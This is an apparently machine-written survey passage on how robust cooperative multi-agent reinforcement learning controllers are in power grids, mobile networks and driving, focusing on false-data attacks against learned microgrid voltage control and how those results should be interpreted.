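# Robustness of cooperative multi-agent control in power grids, mobile networks and automated driving

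## Cooperative control by learning agents, and what can disturb it

In cooperative multi-agent control, several controllers run one physical system together. They share a goal, but each acts separately, based on what it can measure. The controllers may be inverters that connect solar panels to a power grid, base stations that divide up radio capacity in a mobile network, or cars on a road. Engineers have long written the rules for such teams by hand. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the controllers instead learn the rules by trial and error, usually in a simulator and with one common score for the whole team. Each controller is called an agent, and its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions.

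Most of this work is still at the research stage. *GridAnchor* (2026), a proposal for checking AI agents in energy systems, lists safety among the open challenges for learned control of voltage, frequency and energy use. The difficulty is how a team of agents responds when a sensor fails, a radio link drops or someone feeds a controller false data.

### Why not one central controller?

The obvious alternative is to send every measurement to one computer and let it decide everything. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the case against it, and they start with scale: the number of possible joint actions typically grows exponentially with the number of agents. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulated distribution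 network with 38 solar inverters. If each inverter had just five settings, a central learner would face 5³⁸ combinations, about 3.6 × 10²⁶, while 38 separate agents would face five options each. (This is an argument against central learning more than against central control. An optimiser with a good model of the network never has to try the combinations one by one.)

Central control also requires every agent to send its local information to the centre, which becomes impractical or impossible as the team grows. Communication takes time, too. A round trip to a distant server might take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers three metres. If the central unit fails, the whole network fails. The owners of the devices may also not want to share their data at all. *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews* (2025) describes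 such a case, in which the units that restore supply to a small grid keep their dispatch behaviour private from one another. Its design replaces the others' data with a single figure for how much each agent contributes to restoring load.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that central control can do better than local control where communication is fast, free and perfect, since every action can then depend on all the measurements in the system. Local agents have to act on partial information, and much of what this section describes results from that.

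### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is easiest to follow with a single agent. Picture one inverter on a residential power line. At noon the solar panels push power into the line and the voltage climbs, say to 1.06 per unit (p.u.), which is 6% above its nominal value. The inverter can bring it down by absorbing reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that swings back and forth between the grid and a device without doing net work. At each time step the agent reads the situation (the state), picks an amount to absorb (the action) and receives a number (the reward), for instance 1 if the voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. and 0 if it does not. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to find a policy π with a large expected total of rewards:

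$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Researchers call the discounted total the return.

One family of methods keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects the estimate after every step:

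$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),\qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\,y$$

Here y is the return that the latest step points to, s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for absorbing reactive power stands at 10, the inverter earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 12. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new evidence points to 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.18. After very many such corrections the agent simply picks the action with the highest estimate. A second family, the policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly.

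When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network replaces the table. This matters for safety because the network produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### The model of the team

Now put three inverters on the same line, each at its own connection point, or bus. As Li and colleagues describe for their voltage test cases, the voltage at each bus depends on the power at all the others, some buses have no inverter, and each agent can observe only its own zone. So the inverters have to cooperate without seeing the whole line. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is more forbidding than the idea. In Amato's version it has these parts:

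| Part | Symbol | Three inverters on one line |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | $\mathbb{I}$ | The three inverters |
| States | $\mathbb{S}$ | The true voltages, loads and solar output along the whole line |
| Actions | $\mathbb{A}_i$ | How much reactive power inverter i absorbs or injects |
| Transition function | T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and all three actions: the physics of the line, plus weather and customers |
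| Reward function | R | One score for all three, for instance 1 if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. |
| Observations | $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The readings available to inverter i |
| Observation function | O | The probability of each set of readings, given the true state and the actions that led to it |
| Horizon | $\mathcal{H}$ | The number of steps, for instance one day's worth |
| Discount factor | γ | The weight of later rewards |

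The problem is cooperative because the agents share a single reward function, and decentralised because each agent has its own observations. Since no agent sees the true state, each does better if it remembers past observations and actions. For example, an agent that reads a voltage of 1.04 p.u. should respond differently if the voltage has been rising for ten minutes than if it has been falling. A local policy therefore maps the agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action, and the team's joint policy is the set of local policies.

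The model's observation function already includes ordinary sensor error, so a team trained with noisy readings has some experience of noise. Problems start when the noise in the field differs from the noise in training. The basic model does not include messages between agents. Designers who want agents to communicate have to add a channel, which can introduce further faults.

Solving the model exactly is infeasible for realistic systems. Even if each of the three inverters has only two possible readings and two possible actions, an agent can face seven different observation histories over three steps, which allows 2⁷ = 128 local policies and about two million joint ones. Over five steps, the number of joint policies is 2⁹³, roughly 10²⁸. Practical methods are much more efficient than enumeration, but they produce a policy that worked well in the situations that arose during training, with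 no proof of how it will behave in others.

### Training together, acting apart

Most methods avoid part of the difficulty through centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. Training happens in a simulator, where the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent no longer has access to this information and acts only on its own history.

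The extra information can come in through a critic, a second network that estimates how well the whole team is doing and steers the updates of the individual policies. MADDPG and MAPPO, two widely used algorithms, work this way. Other algorithms split a joint estimate into individual ones. The simplest, value decomposition networks, assumes that the team's value is a sum,

$$\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_{i}Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

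where $h_i$ is the history of agent i and $a_i$ its action. Each inverter can then maximise its own term and the team's total comes out at its maximum too. QMIX, a successor, allows any combination in which a higher individual value never lowers the joint one. Amato notes where this should fail: in tasks where the right action for one agent depends on what another is doing at that same moment. He also doubts that central training always pays, since agents that learn side by side without a central critic often do about as well.

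The critic is not used at run time. This removes the single point of failure, but also the only component with information about the whole system. If two inverters start to work from incompatible readings, nothing in the standard design will detect the conflict. *GridAnchor* similarly argues that learned voltage control methods train agents to act well but do not verify the information the agents send each other in operation.

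Joint training also makes the agents depend on one another. Suppose that in the simulator the inverter at the far end of the line always absorbed most of the surplus, because the voltage is highest there. The other two learned to do little, which is a good policy as long as the third one works. If the third inverter then sticks at zero, the voltage rises along the whole line. The two working inverters have spare capacity, but they never learned to use it because the histories they now face hardly ever occurred in training.

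Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in general terms in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They test it in the combat game StarCraft II, where a team of units has to defeat an enemy team. They disabled one or two randomly chosen units and measured how often the rest still won. Win rates fell sharply for most methods, including several designed for robustness.

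Training with broken coordination helped teams cope when a member was disabled. In a StarCraft scenario with eight marines, one of them disabled, Lee and colleagues compared teams whose training differed only in how it corrupted the inputs that carry information about teammates. Teams won 88.4% of games when training had blanked those inputs, but 38.5% when a gradient-based attack had distorted them. In a second scenario with mixed units, the win rates were much closer, at 88.7% and 77.6%. StarCraft is very different from a distribution network, so these percentages don't carry over. The mechanism could still apply, because it requires only agents that trained together and one that drops out.

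### Noise, faults and manipulation

Noise is random error in measurements, messages or actions. A fault is an unintended failure of a component, such as a dead sensor or a stuck agent. Adversarial manipulation is deliberate change to what an agent observes, sends, receives or does, chosen to cause harm. Each can enter the team at several places:

| | Observation | Message | Action | Environment |
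|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The voltage reading jitters | A neighbour's figure arrives slightly wrong | The inverter delivers a little more or less than the command | Sun and demand fluctuate more than in the simulator |
| Fault | The sensor repeats its last value | The link is down for minutes | The inverter sticks at one setting | Part of the line disconnects |
| Manipulation | An attacker alters the reading (false data injection) | An attacker forges a neighbour's message | An attacker sets the inverter's output | Reached only indirectly, through the agents' actions |

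Random errors partly cancel each other, but an attacker can choose errors that don't. Suppose wrong readings make each of 38 inverters absorb one unit too much or too little. Independent errors typically add up to about six units, the square root of 38, whereas errors that an attacker pushes in the same direction add up to 38. A team that tolerates random noise of a given size may therefore still fail under manipulation of the same size, so testing it with random noise does not show whether it can withstand an attack.

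An attacker may be able to disrupt coordination by making the agents disagree, without pushing them all in one direction. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that tries to do this, since agents need a consistent understanding of the situation to coordinate their decisions. On the power line, one inverter would read a high voltage and absorb while its neighbour read a low one and injected. Each response would suit that inverter's own reading, but the two would largely cancel out.

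Lost messages are a milder problem than false ones, because an agent can tell when a message has not arrived but has no such cue when a message arrives intact and is false. According to *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), any radio problem, given proper error detection, amounts to agents being unable to exchange messages for prolonged periods. The paper's method kept learning well with up to 60% of the links between pairs of agents missing at times.

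A claim that a team is robust to attack means little without a threat model, which sets out what the adversary can see, know and change. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an adversary who compromises one agent, reading its observations and replacing its actions while the team is operating. The damage depends on what else the adversary has. An adversary with access to the team's value estimates can pick the action with the lowest estimate at every step, and one with time to practise can train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning with the team's reward reversed.

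Neighbouring agents may not be able to tell a fault from an attack at first, because an inverter that stops absorbing has the same effect on the line whether its electronics failed or an intruder told it to stop. The difference shows later, when the intruder tries something that a broken inverter would not do.

### Robustness and resilience

A disturbance can hurt a team while it lasts, and it can leave the team in a state from which it never properly recovers. Li and colleagues give each property a formula. Let u be one disturbance from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of disturbances under consideration, and $\rho_0$ the usual distribution of starting states $s_0$. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance acts:

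$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]\Big]$$

For resilience, the system starts in a state $s_u$ to which the disturbance has driven it by time $t_u$, and from then on runs undisturbed:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s_u\Big]\Big]$$

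The second formula omits the $u$ under the inner average in the first and uses $\rho_u$, the distribution of disturbed states, in place of $\rho_0$.

Suppose the inverters earn a return of 100 on an undisturbed day and 70 on a day when one sensor gives false values. After a technician repairs the sensor, the inverters start from the disturbed state the fault left behind and earn 95. Robustness is then 70 and resilience 95. Both are plain returns and are meaningful only when compared with the 100. The comparison also requires the run after the repair to be as long as the others and discounting to start afresh, so it makes sense that Li and colleagues begin a new episode from the disturbed state.

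Li and colleagues describe policies that recover well from unusual starting states but fail under persistent noise because they lack fine control. They also describe policies that cope with persistent noise but fail from unusual starting states, which they seldom encountered in training. In their large comparison, the link between these two abilities weakened as disturbances grew.

Much of the literature ignores the distinction and uses "resilience" for both. Neither number is a full description. A resilience of 95 could mean a short drop in performance followed by complete recovery, or a small permanent loss. A robustness of 70 is an average over disturbances, so it could mean that nine disturbances leave 77 and one leaves 7.

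### What a safety-critical operator needs

Kazari and colleagues expect that the use of cooperative MARL where failure is dangerous will depend on its "resilience to noise, faults, and adversarial manipulations". By resilience they mean roughly what Li and colleagues call robustness. They offer the claim as motivation and do not argue for it. It is plausible, but it is a forecast about operators and regulators, and it could be wrong in either direction. Operators might deploy teams of agents that nobody has tested against all three, or reject teams that passed every test because passing does not guarantee resilience.

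Such an operator needs to know how far the voltage can stray and for how long, under the worst disturbance in a stated threat model. A high average return does not show this. If the inverters keep the voltage within limits for 99% of a day, it is outside them for about 14 minutes. Fourteen separate minutes at 1.051 p.u. may do no harm, while one unbroken stretch at 1.15 p.u. could destroy equipment, but a reward that only counts steps within limits would be almost the same for both days.

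The operator also has to find out that something is wrong. Kazari and colleagues point out that robust training can reduce the effect of an attack, but it doesn't help the operator notice the attack or identify the compromised agent. They propose having agents watch their neighbours' actions to detect attacks. Timely detection would let the operator remove or replace the compromised agent, or adjust the policies of the others. Removal only helps if the remaining agents can manage with one fewer, and the StarCraft results give no reason to assume they can.

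A test done before installation also does not stay valid forever. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance for the systems that run physical plant, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other US agencies and counterparts from six other countries. It lists process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes among the risks to availability and reliability. For a team of inverters, drift can occur when half the households on a street have bought electric cars since the training data ended. The operator then has to repeat the tests under the line's current conditions, and needs a simpler controller ready to take over if the team fails them.

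## Voltage control in a small inverter-based grid under false measurements

A microgrid is a small power network with its own generators and storage that serves customers in a place such as a campus or a remote village. It can run connected to the main grid or on its own, which is called islanded operation. When connected, it takes its voltage and frequency from the main grid. When islanded, it has to produce both itself, and if its generators are solar panels, batteries or fuel cells, the software in their inverters controls both. False measurements can then cause this software to disturb the voltage, with no larger grid to hold it steady.

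### Droop and its correction

Several inverters on one small network can't all insist on exactly the nominal voltage. Tiny differences between them would leave one inverter supplying most of the reactive power and the others hardly any. Each inverter therefore lowers its voltage a little as its own reactive output rises, a rule known as droop control:

$$v_i^{*}=V_{n,i}-n_{Q,i}\,Q_i$$

Here $v_i^{*}$ is the target voltage of inverter i, $Q_i$ is the reactive power it supplies and $n_{Q,i}$ is the droop coefficient. The set point $V_{n,i}$ is its target voltage at zero reactive output. An inverter that takes on too much of the load lowers its voltage, and the others take over part of the excess without exchanging messages. A corresponding rule relates frequency to active power.

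Droop control shifts the voltage slightly away from its set point. For example, if the set point is 1.00 p.u. and droop subtracts 0.05 p.u. at full reactive output, the inverter's target voltage at 60% output is 0.97 p.u. A further layer, secondary control, then raises the set point to about 1.03 p.u. to bring the voltage back to 1.00 p.u.

One central controller can choose the set points for all the inverters, but they all then depend on it. In distributed secondary control, neighbouring inverters exchange data and each adjusts its own set points. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) describes secondary control as the part of a microgrid that depends most on communication, and therefore a natural target for attackers.

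### Learning agents choose the set points

*PowerNet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses cooperative MARL to choose the set points in simulated microgrids with 6, 20 and 40 generators. Twenty times a second, each agent picks one of ten set points between 1.00 and 1.14 p.u. It bases this choice on nine electrical readings from its own generator and point of connection, and on a message from each neighbour. Each message is a string of numbers that summarises the neighbour's observations so far. The agents learn in training what to send and how to use what they receive.

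In the 20-generator microgrid, with load disturbances of 25%, PowerNet scored 0.740 and a model predictive controller scored 0.598 (higher is better). Model predictive control uses a model of the network to recalculate the best course of action at every step. Chen and colleagues found that this took about 19 times as long as PowerNet's calculation.

The PowerNet paper does not test the method under attack. Encoding messages may stop an eavesdropper from reading them, but it does not stop an attacker from altering them, so the paper's suggestion that encoded messages are much more secure than raw measurements is only half right. Encoding could even make forgeries harder to spot, because an odd value in a learned code does not stand out the way a reported voltage of 1.4 p.u. does.

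PowerNet's test with a missing generator also provides limited evidence about how the agents would handle a fault. Chen and colleagues disconnected one of the 20 generators and then trained the agents further. These agents adapted faster than agents starting from scratch, but there would be no time for further training if a generator failed in operation.

### Four generators and an attack that learns

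Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues trained an agent to find inputs that made a simulated microgrid's controller less effective (*Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*, 2020). Shereen, Kazari and Dán used the same idea against secondary controllers trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning (*Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, 2023). They describe their work as the first study of false data injection against such controllers in microgrids.

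The simulated microgrid has four generators, three lines and two loads, and runs at 380 V and 60 Hz. Average loads vary by up to 20% from one run to the next, and momentary loads by up to another 5%. Each run lasts 1.2 seconds. Only droop control is active for the first 0.2 seconds, and then secondary control starts.

Each generator has one agent, which observes just four numbers: its own voltage and its own frequency, each at the present step and the step before. The agents exchange no messages in operation. Each one chooses the set point $V_{n,i}$ for its generator and earns a reward that depends on the generator's voltage $v_i$ in p.u.:

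$$R_i=\begin{cases}0.05-|1-v_i| & \text{if } 0.95\le v_i\le 1.05\\ -|1-v_i| & \text{if } 0.8\le v_i<0.95 \text{ or } 1.05<v_i\le 1.2\\ -20 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent's reward is 0.01 at a voltage of 1.04 p.u., −0.06 at 1.06 p.u. and −20 at 1.21 p.u. The voltage bands that determine the reward come from PowerNet, with small changes.

Shereen and colleagues trained one team with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a policy, and another with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has no such limit. Each team trained for 25,000 runs, a little over eight hours of simulated operation. Other algorithms they tried, including two popular ones, did not produce a satisfactory controller.

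They compared the learned teams with what they call a model predictive controller. The law they print for it involves no prediction and no optimisation, so it is a different thing from the controller that PowerNet competed with. It is feedback from a generator's own measurements and its neighbours':

$$\dot V_{n,i}=-c_v\Big[g_i\,(v_i-v_{\text{ref}})+\sum_{j\in N_i}a_{ij}\big(v_i+n_{Q,i}Q_i-v_j-n_{Q,j}Q_j\big)\Big]$$

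The left-hand side is the rate at which the set point changes, and $c_v$ scales it. The term with $g_i$ pushes the generator's voltage towards the nominal value $v_{\text{ref}}$. The sum runs over the neighbours $N_i$, with $a_{ij}=1$ where generator j sends its data to generator i. By the droop equation, a generator's set point is its voltage plus its droop, so the sum pulls neighbouring set points together.

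False data can upset this law. Suppose generators A and B are neighbours, both at exactly 1.00 p.u. with equal droop, and an attacker adds 0.1 p.u. to A's voltage reading. A's voltage now appears too high, both in itself and compared with B's, so A's controller lowers its set point. B's controller receives the same false reading, which makes B's voltage appear too low compared with A's, so it raises its set point and the two generators' voltages diverge.

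Shereen and colleagues also tested a robust variant of this controller, using a method from *Resilient and Cybersecure Distributed Control of Inverter based Islanded Microgrids* (Bidram, Poudel and colleagues, 2020). The method discards information from neighbours that deviate from the rest. It needs a densely connected communication network, which the four generators don't have, so in this test each generator used only its own measurements.

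The attacker can shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., or 38 V, and every frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz, but cannot change the set points directly. The attack is a policy that Shereen and colleagues trained with PPO for 20,000 runs. It observes the true and the falsified readings, and its reward is the negative of the sum of the four generators' rewards.

This powerful adversary knows the layout of the microgrid, the electrical properties of the lines and filters, and the droop coefficients. Shereen and colleagues argue that insiders, reconnaissance or public data could supply this information, and that measurements often travel over public networks without authentication. The attacker doesn't have to know which secondary controller the operator uses, because it can build a substitute, train the attack on it and apply the result to the real microgrid.

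### What the attacks did

Shereen and colleagues trained one attack against each of the four controllers, then tested every attack on every controller. The table shows the maximum deviation from the nominal voltage in p.u., with false data on all four generators.

| Attack trained on | Neighbour feedback | Robust variant | PPO team | A2C team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour feedback | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.089 |
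| Robust variant | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| PPO team | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| A2C team | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

Attacks trained on the same controller they were tested on caused voltage deviations of 0.166 (63 V) for neighbour feedback, 0.133 for its robust variant, 0.048 (18 V) for the PPO team and 0.068 for the A2C team. The PPO team looks safe on these figures, since 0.048 is just within the 5% band.

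But the attack trained on the neighbour-feedback controller pushed the PPO team to 0.066, or 25 V, which is outside the band. All three attacks trained on other controllers harmed the PPO team more than the attack trained on the PPO team itself. An operator who had tested the team only against its own attack would have wrongly concluded that the voltage stays within limits. Keeping the controller secret would not have helped here, because the attacker did better by training on a different one.

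Shereen and colleagues average their maximum deviations over 50 runs, so the deviation in some runs may well have exceeded even 0.066.

The attacker doesn't need access to the whole microgrid either. In almost all the cases that Shereen and colleagues tried, false data on two of the four generators did nearly as much harm as false data on all four. This may be partly due to how they measure harm. If they use the deviation of the worst generator, an attack that has already pushed one generator far off adds little to the measured harm by pushing the others off too. The worst deviation is still what matters to an operator who has to keep every generator within limits.

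### A lower bound on harm

A learned attack shows that a certain amount of harm is possible. It can't show that more is impossible. Let D(a, C) be the deviation that attack a causes under controller C, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks within the budget and let $\hat a$ be the attack that training happened to find. Then

$$D^{*}(C)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}D(a,C)\;\ge\;D(\hat a,C)$$

For the PPO team, the table raises the lower bound on the worst case from 0.048 to 0.066. The true worst case may be larger by an unknown amount.

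Shereen and colleagues attribute the surprising result to randomness in the learned agents' actions. Neighbour feedback responds smoothly, so during training the attacker can tell what effect each false reading had. Learned agents that choose their actions partly at random make that effect harder to see. If they are right, some of the learned teams' apparent advantage comes from being hard to train an attack against, and an attacker can avoid that difficulty by training against a different target.

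Another possible reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the attack's reward adds up the deviations of all four generators over the whole run, while the table reports the maximum deviation. An attack that holds every generator at 0.045 p.u. for a full second can earn more reward than one that pushes a single generator briefly to 0.08. An attack trained directly on the maximum might therefore have caused larger deviations, for both the neighbour-feedback controller and the learned teams.

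The PPO team is safer in the worst case if $D^{*}(\text{PPO})<D^{*}(\text{feedback})$. The experiments show that $D^{*}(\text{PPO})$ is at least 0.066 and $D^{*}(\text{feedback})$ is at least 0.169, but these lower bounds don't settle which value is larger. The ranking is plausible because the learned teams deviated less under all four attacks, though proving it would require an upper bound for the PPO team.

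Upper limits require mathematical analysis of the controller and the network together. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) develops a framework for this analysis on distribution lines under simultaneous attacks on sensors and actuators. *Probabilistic Bounds on the Impact of Potential Data Integrity Attacks in Microgrids* examines whether an attack could bring a microgrid from its present state to an unstable one within a given time. The verification framework covers droop control, a simple formula that is much easier to analyse than a trained neural network.

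### Is learned control safer?

Shereen and colleagues conclude that MARL controllers are significantly more resilient (meaning robust) to false data than model-based ones and could make microgrids safer from attack. The measured gap is large: under the same attack, the PPO team's deviation was always less than half of that under neighbour feedback. It is less clear that learning caused the difference.

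The learned agents in the PPO team use only their own measurements, so a forged reading at A never reaches B's controller. The robust variant also falls back on local measurements, which could explain why it did better than the original. Relying on local measurements can't explain why the robust variant still deviated by 0.133 while the PPO team deviated by at most 0.066, because neither used neighbours' data.

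A more promising explanation, based on the equations, is that the feedback law sets the *speed* at which the set point changes, so it keeps moving the set point for as long as the measured voltages differ from nominal. If an attacker holds every voltage reading 0.1 p.u. too high, the law lowers the voltages until the readings are nominal, leaving the true voltages about 0.1 p.u. too low. This simple attack would have the same effect on any controller that reliably brings the measured voltage back to nominal, because the controller has no other source of information.

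The learned agents choose the set point itself, from two successive pairs of readings, with no running total of past errors. A false reading of 1.10 p.u. leads to some lower set point, and there the matter rests. How far the set point moves depends on how strongly the policy reacts to its inputs. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, write this as

$$\Delta a_i\approx J\,\delta_i$$

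where $\delta_i$ is a small error in agent i's observation, $\Delta a_i$ is the resulting change in its action and J is the matrix of the policy's sensitivities. A policy with a small J is hard to fool with false measurements. It also responds weakly to true ones. In the extreme case, a controller that ignored its sensors and always sent 1.03 p.u. would be completely immune to false data injection, and useless once the load changed by more than its designer expected.

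Nobody has shown that the PPO team works like this, but it would fit another result. Shereen and colleagues also tried random false readings and found that these could do more damage under neighbour feedback than the learned attacks did to the learned teams. They drew the random errors from between zero and the budget, so the voltage errors are never negative and average 0.05 p.u. This amounts to a steady bias with some jitter, unlike ordinary sensor noise. A control law that keeps correcting until the readings look normal will follow such a bias.

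A fair test would compare the controllers under attack and also after a large, genuine disturbance, such as the loss of a generator or a load change well beyond the 20% used in training. The learned team would need to perform well in both cases to have a real advantage, since a team that copes with false data but fails in a genuine emergency only gives the operator a different weakness. PowerNet's results with 25% load disturbances are somewhat encouraging, although its agents had far more information, including messages that an attacker could forge.

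The short runs are another limitation. Secondary control is active for only one second per run, which is too short to test slow attacks. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids* includes a slow ramp among its six attack patterns, which adds a very small slope to the voltage correction. It also describes generators drifting apart when their controllers keep using stale data. Both processes may have little visible effect within one second.

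The learned agents control only the voltage. A neighbour-feedback law of the same form as the one for voltage still controls frequency, and the attacker can also falsify frequency readings. By the reasoning above, a uniform false offset of 0.6 Hz in those readings would shift the whole microgrid's frequency by about 0.6 Hz, regardless of which controller regulated the voltage. Shereen and colleagues report only voltage deviations. A microgrid using the PPO agents as tested would still be open to attack through its frequency control.

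### Six inverters and an unstable microgrid

Taher and Sarwat (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*. They simulated an islanded microgrid with six inverters on the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test system, controlled by a cooperative team of agents trained with an actor-critic method. The team worked satisfactorily in normal conditions, but it lost coordination and the microgrid became unstable when the agents received false measurements or when an attacker manipulated the voltage references at the inverters. Taher and Sarwat interpret these results as showing fundamental limitations of conventional cooperative reinforcement learning.

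Shereen and colleagues claim that learned control deviates less than one particular alternative, while Taher and Sarwat claim that it can fail outright. Both claims could be true, and a feedback controller might also have failed on the 14-bus microgrid.

Several design differences could explain why one learned team stayed within about 0.07 p.u. while another became unstable. Taher and Sarwat attribute the vulnerability to cooperative learning's reliance on shared measurements, communication and reward feedback. When agents share data in operation, an attacker can reach several controllers through one sensor, but the agents of Shereen and colleagues share no data in operation.

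Manipulating voltage references differs from falsifying measurements because it takes effect after the agent has made its choice. In the droop equation, a forged set point shifts the inverter's target voltage by the full amount of the forgery. However well the agent has learned to handle doubtful measurements, it can't undo this shift unless it detects the effect and compensates, and the other inverters have to make up the rest. Shereen and colleagues didn't test this attack. *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids* examines a learned attack that alters the droop coefficients themselves, which can make the microgrid unstable.

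The size and duration of the attack also matter, as does the training method. Even within the four-generator microgrid, the A2C team did worse than the PPO team under every attack, so a result for one MARL algorithm is weak evidence of how another will perform. Finding out which of these differences matters most would require running both kinds of team on the same microgrid, with the same attack budget, with and without messages.

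Work on frequency control suggests that removing the messages wouldn't be enough. Dini and colleagues trained three agents with MADDPG to control three areas of a larger simulated grid, the IEEE 39-bus system. In operation, each agent acts only on observations from its own area. Small random errors in one area's frequency and power-flow readings severely disturbed control there and also harmed the other two areas, since power lines connect them. The disturbance outlasted the attack by several seconds. Dini and colleagues attribute this to false data contaminating a running total of past control errors, which is one of the agents' inputs. The four-generator agents lack this kind of memory, and the result fits the idea that controllers with a running total are more vulnerable to false data.

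They then retrained the agents with deliberately harmful errors in their observations, and the retrained team kept the frequency deviations small under attack. However, the attack in that final test again consisted of random errors, so the result doesn't show how the team would perform against an adversary that had learned to exploit it.

A single learning agent controlling a whole microgrid has similar problems. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) reports simulations in which subtle manipulation significantly degraded control without setting off conventional monitoring. Very large false readings blinded the controller completely but were easier for operators to notice. Simultaneous attacks on observations and actions temporarily destabilized both voltage and frequency. These findings support Taher and Sarwat's view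 that learned control can fail, but they don't show whether hand-written control would have done better.

### Tests on hardware

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. The review *Fusion of Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Microgrid Control* (2022) lists the test platform for each method it covers. It lists a numerical simulator for PowerNet and several other methods, and a dSPACE board, which runs control software in real time, for one frequency controller.

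Since then, learned controllers have been tested under more realistic conditions. *Distributed secondary control for DC microgrids using two-stage multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents trained with PPO to control a direct-current microgrid. The team was tested on a hardware-in-the-loop platform, where real devices interact with a network simulated in real time. The method shared current between the generators faster than before and includes a safety mechanism against random noise.

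A group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where Shereen and colleagues also worked, demonstrated its multi-agent method for inverters on a real microgrid platform, according to Digital Futures, a research centre at KTH. KTH's *AI for Energy* page says only that part of the solution was tested on hardware. Neither account mentions attacks. The agents work without real-time communication, and the group is now collaborating with converter suppliers and grid operators on practical use.

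*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests agents that were trained while an adversary altered the voltage set points of inverters in a group of connected microgrids. On a real-time test-bed, a 50-second attack lowered the set points of all the inverters that establish the grid's voltage. The learned controllers kept the voltages bounded, whereas the inverters lost stability without them.

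This is the best evidence so far that learned agents can withstand the sort of attack that defeated Taher and Sarwat's agents, at least after training against it. But the baseline had no additional controller, and the test used the same type of attack as the training. The test doesn't show what happens when the attacker falsifies the measurements instead.

Real equipment also produces errors of its own. *Development of a Practical Secondary Control for Hardware Microgrids* (2025) describes how lost data packets and rounding errors in Modbus, a common industrial communication protocol, disturbed secondary control. The remedy, which includes averaging the readings and limiting how often the controller may act, worked on a 500 kVA laboratory microgrid with two commercial inverters and a diesel generator. The simulation of Shereen and colleagues includes neither packet loss nor rounding errors,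 so a policy trained in it would first encounter both in the field.

*Vulnerability Identification and Remediation of FDI Attacks in Islanded DC Microgrids* used several learning agents to construct stealthy false-data attacks on the distributed control of a direct-current microgrid, and confirmed the method in laboratory experiments that allowed for communication delays and load changes. Running such an attack against a team of learned agents on a platform like KTH's would most directly test whether the advantage that Shereen and colleagues measured exists outside their simulator.

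## Many solar inverters sharing control of one network's voltage

A distribution feeder is the line that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. It normally stays connected to the main grid, so its inverters only have to correct the voltage, not produce it as they do in an islanded microgrid. A feeder may have dozens of solar inverters with different owners, and each one's correction also changes the voltage its neighbours measure.

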